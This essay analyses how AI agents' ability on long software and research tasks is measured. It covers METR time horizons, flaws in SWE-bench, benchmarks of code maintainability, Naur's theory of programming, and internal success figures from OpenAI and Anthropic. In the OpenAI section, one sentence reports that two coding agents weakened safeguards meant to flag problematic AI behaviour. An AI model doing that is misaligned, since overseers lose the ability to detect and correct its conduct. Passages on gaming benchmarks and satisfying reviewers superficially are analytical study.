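Results are weaker on tasks that cannot be scored automatically. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, and the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it judged poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

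METR (2026) tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, on conceptual reasoning and on a task in which the agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report on it. The November update included more tasks like these. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America reports that when AI models were asked to design evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if the bar is a minimum standard of quality and a useful design is one that METR would actually run. On this reading, models improved from clearly inadequate to marginal in a year but still didn't produce an evaluation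 that METR wanted to use.

Designing an evaluation has a lot in common with deciding what software to build. Somebody has to work out what the users need to know, notice which easy measurement would mislead them, and leave out what doesn't matter. A model that is weak at this may also be weak at finding out what the head librarian wants from her figures on repeat visitors. The evidence is thin, though, because METR has only a few such tasks, and one year's improvement on one task is too little to establish a trend. METR researcher Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that work of this kind is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

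### Why long tasks fail

LeCun's arithmetic for errors in long answers also applies to a job that any single mistake would ruin. If the job has 100 steps, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it 37% of the time. At 99.9% a step, it finishes about 90% of the time. The same arithmetic explains how small gains in accuracy per step can make horizons grow so fast. At 99% a step, an agent has about an even chance of finishing a job of 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing one of 693 steps, about ten times as long.

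The philosopher Toby Ord built a simple model from this idea in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then halves at regular intervals, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The horizon *t* for a success rate *p* is *h* × log₂(1/*p*), where *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 0.15 of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, these are 8.7 hours, 4.1 hours and 23 minutes.

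Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's original results well. He warned that it might not hold for other sets of tasks, and noticed that people's success declined less quickly on long tasks than it would imply. Later figures suggest that it doesn't quite describe AI agents either, because they fail more than expected on short tasks and less than expected on long ones. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 0.18 of its 50% horizon, and the ratio was about 0.2 for the earlier models that Kwa and colleagues tested. Given GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, a constant failure rate would mean 88% success on 25-minute tasks and 9% on eight-hour tasks, while METR's curve gives 80% and 26%.

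One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, perhaps because they recover from some mistakes or because the start is the riskiest part. The pattern could also arise because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a half-life of ten hours on half the tasks at every length and 30 minutes on the other half. Ord's formula then holds exactly for each half. Across all the tasks, however, the model has a 50% horizon of about 97 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The ratio therefore can't show whether the risk of failure falls during a task.

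An AI's failure on large tasks is not in itself a sign of a fixed limit. If errors accumulate at a steady rate, every agent will fail once tasks are long enough, and halving its error rate doubles the length it can handle. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

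A fixed limit would produce a different pattern. If one step in every thousand needed something that no amount of training could supply, an agent's horizon could never go past 693 steps, however good it became at the other steps, and growth would slow as it got close. So far, METR's estimates have shown doubling times getting shorter instead. But those estimates come from tasks with checkable answers. Work that needs judgement might contain steps that training can't teach, and there are too few measurements of it to tell.

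### Disputes about the measurements

People widely share screenshots of METR's chart, often to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises this use of the chart, partly because the tasks differ so much from real jobs. METR's researchers had already listed many of the differences. Their original tasks came with clear instructions, needed little background knowledge, and had results that a program could score. An engineer who maintains a system, by contrast, relies on what she remembers of its past faults and on knowing whether her employer wants a quick patch or a thorough repair.

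Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* gives the examples of irreversible mistakes, attempts that use up limited resources, and difficulty telling whether the solver's own actions caused something. Among tasks that took people equally long, models did worse on the messier ones, so messiness hindered AI more than people. However, models improved at similar rates on the more and less messy tasks, and Kwa and colleagues found no levelling-off on the messier ones. This is good evidence that progress isn't confined to tidy problems, though it is a weaker answer to the objection that even METR's messiest tasks are tidy by the standards of a real workplace.

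The researchers also had agents attempt a small number of repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix an issue as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results matched their time horizons only when the researchers used the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for the new tasks, a 27-hour task would take an engineer who knew the code between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. Nobody has shown that it holds, and new projects have no maintainer to compare with. But if "human level" means a typical professional working on a system she knows, the headline figure overstates AI's ability. Naam (2026) points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that laboratories' records of their own AI use also yield much shorter horizons than METR's.

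Developers might also train for the test. shash42 (*How to game the METR plot*, 2025) argued that people were relying on the chart far too much, and that a company could lengthen its model's measured horizon by training on cybersecurity contests. The original set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so a few extra successes could change an estimate a lot. The tasks added later make this harder but don't rule it out.

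The human times are another weak point. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January revision and estimated the rest. Most of the times in the November update are estimates too. Measuring them would be expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

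In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in November to find out how much errors in these times could matter. METR's method treats the average time of successful attempts as exact and ignores failed attempts. If two people finish a task in four hours and a third gives up after eight, METR records four hours, but the task would probably take a typical person longer. Taking failures into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

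A consistent error in the human times could change the horizons more. If the times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress. Yet doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR supposes, every model's horizon doubles, and the ratio between one year's models and the next year's stays the same.

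ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, it has understated how long those tasks would take an ordinary professional. Recent models' estimated horizons, which depend most on the hard tasks, would then be too short, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. METR's January revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, mostly by changing which tasks it used. The estimated growth rate is therefore robust to errors in the human times, but less so to the choice of tasks.

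Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no measure of AI ability has a proper unit. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody knows whether going from a one-hour horizon to two is the same increase in ability as going from ten hours to twenty. He thinks that without such a unit, claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" have no clear meaning.

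This is right about ability in general, as Ord's model illustrates. In that model, a horizon that doubles every few months corresponds to an error rate that halves every few months, so a chart of the percentage of steps the same agents did correctly would flatten out just below 100%. But an employer who wants to know whether an agent can do a three-day job doesn't need a unit of ability. Human working time is a reasonable scale for that purpose, provided that the tests contain jobs like hers.

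### SWE-bench and its faulty tests

SWE-bench, the best-known alternative to METR's tests, takes its problems from real software projects. A model receives a project's code from before a bug was fixed, along with a description of the bug, and must write its own fix. It succeeds if its fix passes the tests that accompanied the human one. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that software developers had checked. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to this set and again found exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, with a shorter doubling time than on METR's tests.

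By February 2026 OpenAI no longer trusted SWE-bench Verified. The company audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so they rejected repairs that worked. Others checked for extra features that nobody had asked for. The share of flawed problems may differ among the rest, since OpenAI audited only ones that o3 found difficult. But those 82 problems are about 16% of the whole set, so many apparent failures near the top of the scale were caused by flawed tests.

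OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original human fixes from memory, because their training data included code from these public projects. Unlike the earlier error, this one makes models look better than they are. Together, the two errors make a difference of a few points between high scores hard to interpret.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder test from Scale AI with 1,865 problems from 41 projects. Many of the problems require changes to several files. The best models solved about 23% when the test came out in September 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 77.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the room for improvement on the test was gone within eight months. Mythos 5 later generally outperformed Claude Mythos Preview on METR's hardest tasks.

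Epoch AI combines results from several software-engineering benchmarks into one index, so the index is less affected when a single test becomes too easy. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 on this index and GPT-6 Astra 164. On the equivalent index for mathematics, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170. Its lead in mathematics did not carry over to software engineering, even though both skills have checkable answers.

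## Tests of whether AI-written code can be maintained

SWE-bench and most of METR's tasks end when the tests pass, but two fixes that pass the same tests can leave very different amounts of work for whoever changes the code next.

Suppose the library has just allowed ninety-minute bookings, and this time the tests cover the clash check, the calendar page and the monthly report. One engineer patches each component with the same condition, which counts ninety minutes for the new kind of booking and sixty for any other. Another restructures the system by storing a length with every booking, filling in sixty minutes for the old ones, and writing one function that all three components use to work out when a booking ends. Both versions pass every test. The patched version took less time and didn't change the old records, so it may look better at first.

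Then the library allows two-hour bookings. An engineer working on the restructured version adds the new length in one place, but in the patched version she has to find every component that contains the condition. If she has a 95% chance of finding each one, she finds all three 86% of the time. By the fifth year, colleagues may have copied the condition into five more components, and her chance of finding all eight would be 66%.

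### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 36 problems with three to eight steps each, 196 steps in all. At the first step the agent receives a specification and an empty folder. At each later step it receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but no record of how it wrote that code. It never sees the tests. The specifications describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the design and must build on it in later steps. For example, one problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The tool starts with text searches of Python files, and later steps add two more languages, searches by the code's structure, automatic corrections and then three more languages. An agent that built Python into every part of its first version has to rewrite the tool at the second step and again at the fifth.

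None of the 15 models completed a whole problem without a fault. The tests at each step include those from all earlier steps, and the best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 29 of the 196 steps (14.8%). It passed all the new tests at 55 steps, but at nearly half of those, something older was broken. It passed the tests of core behaviour at 131 steps.

Newer models have barely improved on the strictest measure. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the best strict result is GPT-6 Astra's 32 steps (16.3%), though the leaderboard doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The best core result rose from 67% to 74%. That is little progress for a year in which METR's time horizons doubled every few months. The strict measure is hard to pass because the hidden tests include cases that the specification doesn't spell out, and one wrong guess at the first step can spoil every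 later one. Orlanski and colleagues checked that each problem was solvable in principle, but they report no attempts by human programmers, so we don't know whether a good engineer would pass 20% of the steps or 90%.

The researchers also measured the code itself. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions. To calculate it, they give each function a mass,

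mass = *C* × √*L*,

where *L* is its number of lines and *C* is its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it (roughly one more than its number of decision points). Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with *C* above 10. If a program has one function of complexity 12 and 100 lines (mass 120) and one of complexity 4 and 25 lines (mass 20), its erosion is 120/140, or 86%.

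Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, the function had a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options, although one shared function could have handled them all. The patched booking system has the same weakness.

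For a human comparison, Orlanski and colleagues took up to 30 versions each from the histories of 473 open-source Python projects.

| Code | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Human projects, latest version | 19% | 34% |
| All agents, average over steps | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5, told only to meet the specification | 32% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5, also told to avoid bloat | 21% | 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, run with the best strict result | 16% | 56% |

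Agents' code was about twice as verbose and twice as eroded as people's, and its erosion grew about five times as fast per step. These comparisons are rough. Each step in the benchmark adds a set of features, whereas two sampled versions of a human project might differ by a small edit or by years of work. The researchers also based their patterns of wasteful code partly on what agents write, so the patterns may detect agents' wasteful code more readily than people's. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects with enough history to judge, and verbosity rose in 68%.

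When the prompt warned against bloat and overgrown functions, GPT-5.5's erosion fell below the human average, but the model passed only 18 steps on the strict measure instead of 29. The tidier code still got worse from step to step in most cases. GPT-6 Astra's low verbosity is harder to interpret because Snorkel AI doesn't label the runs by prompt, and some of the older results match runs that included the warning.

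It is also unclear how much erosion matters to an agent. Orlanski and colleagues found that erosion at one step had a correlation of −0.02 with the pass rate at the next step and 0.17 with the cost. The length of the code was a better predictor, at −0.21 and 0.50, though code also gets longer as the specifications get more demanding. Within eight steps, then, an agent was hardly more likely to fail when the program it had to extend was more eroded. Orlanski explains in an introductory post, also called *SlopCodeBench*, that "slop" refers to surface patterns and isn't a judgement of overall quality.

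### Agents that build on their own mistakes

SlopCodeBench can't show whether later steps go badly because of the agent's earlier code or because they are harder. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes. It reconstructs parts of the histories of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of new functionality that changes 27 files on average. An agent starts each milestone from the project's real code at that point in one condition, and from whatever it produced at the earlier milestones in the other.

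Leading models scored over 80% when they started from the real code, but the best score was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6, when they built on their own earlier code. The drop was steepest on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 93% to 21%. Since the milestones were the same, the agents' earlier work must account for most of the difference.

*Agentic Software* (2026) calls these figures success rates, but each is the harmonic mean of two measures, recall (*R*) and precision (*P*). Recall is the share of tests for the new features that the agent gets to pass. If the agent fixes *F* tests and breaks *B* that used to pass, precision is (*F* + 1)/(*F* + *B* + 1). The harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), is low if either measure is low. An average milestone has 17 tests of new features and 6,218 tests of existing ones. An agent that passed all 17 and broke 50 of the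 others would leave more than 99% of the existing tests passing, but its precision would be 18/68, or 26%, and its score 42%. Software that mostly works can therefore score 38%. The score can also overstate how often agents fully complete a milestone, since no agent completed more than 13.4% of the milestones without a failing test.

Agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate, but existing features broke faster than the agents repaired them. In *EvoClaw*, an article under the benchmark's former name, Deng and Chen project that Opus 4.6's score would level off at about 45% however long it continued, and suggest that more iterations would not let an agent finish a project. They based the projection on chains of only 9 to 23 milestones, fitted with a type of curve that always levels off. The projection also covers only one model. With the same agent software, Opus 4.5 scored 26%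 and Opus 4.6 scored 36%, and Anthropic has since replaced the generation both belong to. The newest models that Deng and colleagues tested date from early 2026.

Another test, *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025), makes each task larger instead of linking tasks together. It gave agents the release notes for the next version of a Python project and asked for all the changes at once. Each of the 48 tasks involves an average of 21 files and 874 tests. GPT-5.2 solved 23% of the tasks, compared with 73% of the single repairs in SWE-bench Verified.

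Le and colleagues name the newer GPT-5.4 as the best model, at 25%, but their results include a higher score of 39.6% for GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. GLM-4.7 scored 4.2% with different agent software, so the tools around a model can matter more than the choice of model. The results are also imprecise, since a score of 25% on 48 tasks is compatible with a true rate from 15% to 39%.

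SWE-EVO is weaker evidence about maintenance than the chained milestones, because every task starts from a clean human release and the agent never has to build on its own earlier code. Le and colleagues point out that their scoring doesn't measure maintainability. An AI judge also attributed over 60% of GPT-5's failures to misreading the release notes, which is closer to misunderstanding a request than to writing code that nobody can extend.

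### What human developers make of the code

Project maintainers decide every week whether changes are good enough to accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers judged AI-written changes of the kind SWE-bench scores. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging adds it to the project. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

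Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests. Because maintainers are inconsistent and sometimes reject good work, METR also had them review human-written changes. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* describes these as a way of setting a normal standard. METR used the verdicts on the human-written changes to adjust for the inconsistency, and the figure of about half includes that adjustment.

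Some of the rejections had nothing to do with maintainability. A summary of the study by daily.dev gives poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure to do the main job as reasons. In the last two cases, the change didn't work and the tests had missed it. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after a maintainer objected, so METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit. A maintainer's verdict is also a prediction, based on long experience, about whether a change will cause trouble later, and the study didn't check whether the rejected changes would have done so.

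In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Markus Borg and colleagues tested how easily developers could extend code that others had written with an AI assistant. Their experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new developers each received one of the resulting programs at random and had to extend it without AI, not knowing whether AI had been used to write it.

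The assistant cut the median time for the first phase by about 31%, with no sign that this speed made the code harder to maintain. Developers in the second phase were slightly faster with the AI-assisted code, and their results scored slightly higher on an automated measure of code quality, but neither difference was statistically significant overall.

This is the only one of these experiments in which randomly assigned people had to change the code afterwards, and it showed no sign of harm. But it tested only one later change to one small application, and one change to the patched booking system would also have gone reasonably well. The developers in the first phase also chose what to accept from the assistant, so the code had a human author who understood it. Code that an agent writes alone over eight steps is quite different. The finding is good evidence that professionals can use AI without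 making code harder for others to maintain, but it has little bearing on whether agents can write maintainable code without professionals.

### A signal that arrives late

If reinforcement learning scores code by today's tests, the patched and restructured booking systems earn the same reward. If the developers also reward speed, the patched one earns more. *Agentic Software* observes that agents focus on finishing the current task and don't consider the problems their design decisions will cause later. Training on tasks that end when the tests pass doesn't reward agents for considering those problems.

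One comparison in Deng and colleagues' results fits this explanation. GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 that OpenAI specialised for coding, scored 13% on the chained milestones, while the general model scored 23%. But the next Codex version scored 29%, so specialising in code doesn't always have this effect.

Developers could reward good design directly, but doing so would be expensive. Suppose an agent completes the next change 80% of the time from the restructured booking system and 60% of the time from the patched one. A developer would need about 80 attempts from each starting point to have a good chance of telling them apart, whereas the original tests take seconds. Over a longer series of changes, the developer also has to work out which decision caused a failure. If the twelfth change fails, the cause could be any of the previous eleven. Deng and colleagues spent about $71, or roughly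 $5 a milestone, running Claude Opus 4.5 through one project's milestones, and reinforcement learning needs a great many attempts.

One remedy is to train agents on sequences of changes anyway, but find ways to produce the sequences with less work. Deng and colleagues built theirs with an automated system that reads a project's history, groups the changes into milestones and works out which depend on which. The system still needs human help at two stages and can't yet handle very long histories. Other researchers already build single training tasks in a similar way, so chains of tasks are a natural next step.

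A quicker substitute is to have another model review the code as soon as it is written, but it's hard to know what the reviewer should look for. Most reviewers would like GPT-5.5's tidier code in SlopCodeBench, but the tidiness didn't help the model pass more of the later steps. An agent that learned to satisfy such a reviewer might learn only to write code that looks maintainable. The review would be more informative if the reviewer had to use the code. LibraryDesignBench, which Snorkel AI also lists, takes this approach. It measures how well agents design libraries (collections of code for other programs to use) that other agents can use. Opus 5.5 leads with 48.9%.

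Persistent notes are a remedy that requires no new training. After the trouble with ninety-minute bookings, an agent could record that three components depend on a booking's length, and read the note before the next change. Zhou and colleagues describe agents that keep such lessons, along with reusable procedures and small tools they have made. An agent may draw too general a rule from a repair that worked, and may also learn something useful about the cause of a problem from an attempt that failed. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge a note by whether it helps with later tasks, but they find that most evaluations still cover only one task at a time.

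### Naur's theory of programming

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is an understanding in the programmers' minds, which he called a theory. In his view, the code and its documentation express only part of it, so even good notes may leave out what matters most. A programmer who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the real-world task it supports and why it is written as it is, and can see how a new requirement resembles something the program already does.

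Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. One group wrote it, and a second group set out to extend it for a slightly different language. The second group had the code, full documentation and advice from the first group. Several of its proposals still ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that the documentation discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without the first group's help, Naur found that the original structure was still visible but that additions had made it useless.

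He concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs, and that nobody can rebuild the theory from documentation alone. He thought a new team would often do better to discard the old code and solve the problem again.

An agent that starts each session with only the code is like Naur's second group, except that it can't ask the original programmers. SlopCodeBench deliberately creates this situation by wiping the agent's memory between steps, and the seven pairs of branches in Opus 4.7's main function closely resemble the patches Naur complained about. The agents in Deng and colleagues' study kept a working memory, which their software summarised when it became too full. Midway through a chain, they needed about 17% fewer actions than agents that started fresh at the same milestones, presumably because they already knew the code. After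 each major summary, they went back to reading and searching the code. These findings suggest that the agents had something like Naur's theory for a while and lost part of it when their memory was summarised.

Naur's argument is stronger against systems with small memories than against machines in general. He thought the theory of a program couldn't be written down because it depends on recognising similarities, which nobody can reduce to rules. Like Dreyfus's argument, this has less force against neural networks, which don't rely on written rules. A model might hold a theory of a program in its parameters if its developers kept training it on that program's history. Many human projects have also outlived their founders, which suggests that Naur's word "death" is too strong for what happens to a program when its team leaves. But his compiler example is a useful warning against ending tests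 of maintainability early. The second group's patches might well have passed every test, and the damage took years to become obvious.

### Maintainable by whom?

Orlanski and colleagues judge machine code by the standard of human code. That makes sense if people will maintain the code, but different rules might apply if agents will, since much advice about code is meant to suit human limits. The condition repeated in eight components is dangerous mainly because a person may overlook one of them. An agent that searches the whole program before each change might find all eight every time, so the duplication would cause it little trouble. The near-zero correlation between erosion and later failures in SlopCodeBench is some evidence for this view.

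There are also reasons to expect that much the same qualities make code easier for both AI agents and people to maintain. Long code costs more to work on, since the operator pays for every fragment of text that the model reads, and length was the best predictor of cost in SlopCodeBench. Searching only helps with duplicates that look alike. The original monthly report assumed one-hour bookings without mentioning their length, and an agent can overlook a component like that as easily as a person can. Models also learned to program from human code, so they may well work best with code organised the way people organise it.

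Deng and colleagues' results are more damaging to the idea that agents already write code suited to machines. Their agents did well on code written by people but badly on their own. If the agents' style only looked bad to people, the agents should have handled their own code better. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counts an unrepaired fault against the agent again at later milestones. But an agent that was good at maintaining its own code would have repaired more of those faults.

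Better agents could change this, and the owner of the software would then have to decide whether any person needs to understand it. The council may want proof that the library deletes visitors' names after twelve months. A test can check that the names have gone from the main records, but somebody has to understand the system to know where else copies might be. The library might also want to change supplier, which is difficult if only one company's model can work on its code. Human engineers would probably see the code only when the agents had failed, so they would have to learn it while trying to solve its hardest problems. Code written for agents to maintain would have to be considerably cheaper or better to make up for these disadvantages.

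## What happens on real projects

METR's tests and the coding benchmarks use tasks that researchers chose and prepared. On a real project, an engineer gives the agent whatever needs doing next, and often nobody has written a test for it. AI companies now publish some figures on how well their own agents do this kind of work.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI estimates that its agents' unaided success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes reports a rise from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users.

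In September, OpenAI explained that it used an AI classifier to decide whether an agent had succeeded at such tasks. It sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated the method for its November comparison, so the two reports may not match exactly. With either method, a classifier can only count the faults that somebody has found by the time it runs. It could easily have counted the library's ninety-minute repair as a success, months before anyone noticed the wrong totals in the monthly report.

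Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed. Suppose monitoring made up a tenth of the tasks in one month and half in a later month, with serving code making up the rest. At the success rates above, the overall rate would rise from 30% to 52% even if the agents had not improved. Changes in task choice can also hide improvement, because people who come to trust an agent may give it harder problems.

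The figures also lack a human comparison. Nobody gave people the same tasks with the same instructions and a three-hour limit, so we don't know whether they would have finished 60% or 95%. In METR's original tests, skilled people failed about half of their attempts at the largest group of tasks.

OpenAI's agents do much of their useful work with people. In the six months before the September report, a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Staff found the agents especially good at troubleshooting. Attendance fell at office hours that several teams held to help researchers with their experiments, and one team ended its sessions to work on other system improvements.

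The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes what the researchers themselves thought of the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff to have frontier agents for three months. Yet in interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the training of GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI, damage that may not show up in a count of completed tasks.

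### Naam's comparison with METR's trend

Naam used the internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. He compared the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside each company with the length METR's trend implies. He calculated the implied time horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

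| At 80% success | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon inside the company, implied by Naam's ratios | About 12 minutes | About 9 minutes |
| Horizon implied by METR's trend for the company's own model | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Horizon implied for the best model on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |

OpenAI's published success rates give a similar result. If the two groups of tasks have typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a METR-style curve through the October figures gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The 50% horizon is roughly a twelfth of the 27 hours METR reported for the best public models, and the gap is much larger at 80%.

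Naam considers three objections. One is that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for the conversion. Because horizons grow exponentially, a small error in a model's score becomes a large error in hours. If five points on the index correspond to a doubling, a score that is ten points too high makes the horizon four times too long. METR's November result suggests that something like this happened. METR's 27 hours were at 50% success, whereas Naam's 26.7 hours are at 80%. For earlier models, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% one. At that ratio, the 80% horizon here would be 5.4 hours, and the gap between the best model and OpenAI's agents would be about 27 times instead of 133. This correction is rough, since METR's new tasks may be harder than its old ones.

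Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That could explain why the ratios are so much larger when Naam uses the best model from any company, but it doesn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's own model with its own work. The gap might still be smaller for real work at Anthropic. Naam could not check this because Anthropic had not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

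The third objection is that some tasks were impossible as set. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that is really in another team's system, or to make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong. Even a minority of such tasks can greatly shorten the measured 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, the measured horizon would be five to six times shorter than the horizon for possible tasks. If 19% are impossible, it would be about 40 times shorter, as large as the whole gap for Google. At 20% or more, even a very good agent would have no meaningful 80% horizon. A good engineer would still do something useful with an impossible task, such as finding out why it can't be done and telling whoever asked.

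The human times probably differ as well. Tasks at OpenAI usually go to researchers who work with the code every day, whereas METR timed newcomers. METR found a 5- to 18-fold difference between newcomers and maintainers. Combined with ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for errors in the human times, this could account for most or all of a 33-fold gap. The shorter horizon would still be the relevant one for work on a familiar system.

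Some of the gap must come from real difficulty. In January, METR (2026) pointed out that all the tasks in one of its main sets were self-contained, whereas most human projects lasting months require collaboration, and that none of its tasks involved going back and forth with a person. An employer should therefore not assume that an agent with a 27-hour horizon can do three days of an engineer's work.

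### What a low but rising success rate shows

The success rate doubled in seven months to 46%, which is still well short of reliable. Someone could cite the current rate as evidence that AI will stall, or the growth as evidence that it will surpass engineers, but neither is enough to predict where the improvement will end.

Suppose success on the two-to-four-hour tasks follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. OpenAI's two figures, 23% in March and 46% in October, exactly fit both a curve that levels off at 100% and one that levels off at 60%. By the following May, the first curve would have reached about 71% and the second about 57%.

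Agents that fail at more than half of such tasks have not replaced the researchers who set them, whatever their benchmark scores. The upward trend also counts against the claim that agents had already reached their limit in March, unless most of the rise came from changes in delegation.

Agents' reliability may also be improving more slowly than their average performance. On the curve fitted to OpenAI's figures, the 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, but the 80% horizon grows only from 13 minutes to 16. This fits Naam's observation that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicted. The 80% values lie well outside the range of the published success rates, so they depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If the pattern is real, agents are gaining the ability to complete much longer tasks some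 of the time, but are not getting much more reliable on short ones.

We could learn more about whether AI faces a limit from its results on particular kinds of work than from its overall success rate. If success at writing serving code stayed near 25% for several generations of models while success at monitoring approached 100%, that would suggest an obstacle specific to serving code. A single measurement of each isn't enough to show such a pattern.

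### Faster research at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research and development Claude does, rather than how often it succeeds. It presents this measure as a way for the public to track how far AI is building its own successors. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026 Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. In one case Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

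The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) explains how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into 378 detailed categories within a larger hierarchy. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. The sample includes work that nobody gave to an agent, which OpenAI's success rates leave out. But a Claude model is grading how much of the work Claude does, and the index doesn't measure how good the work was.

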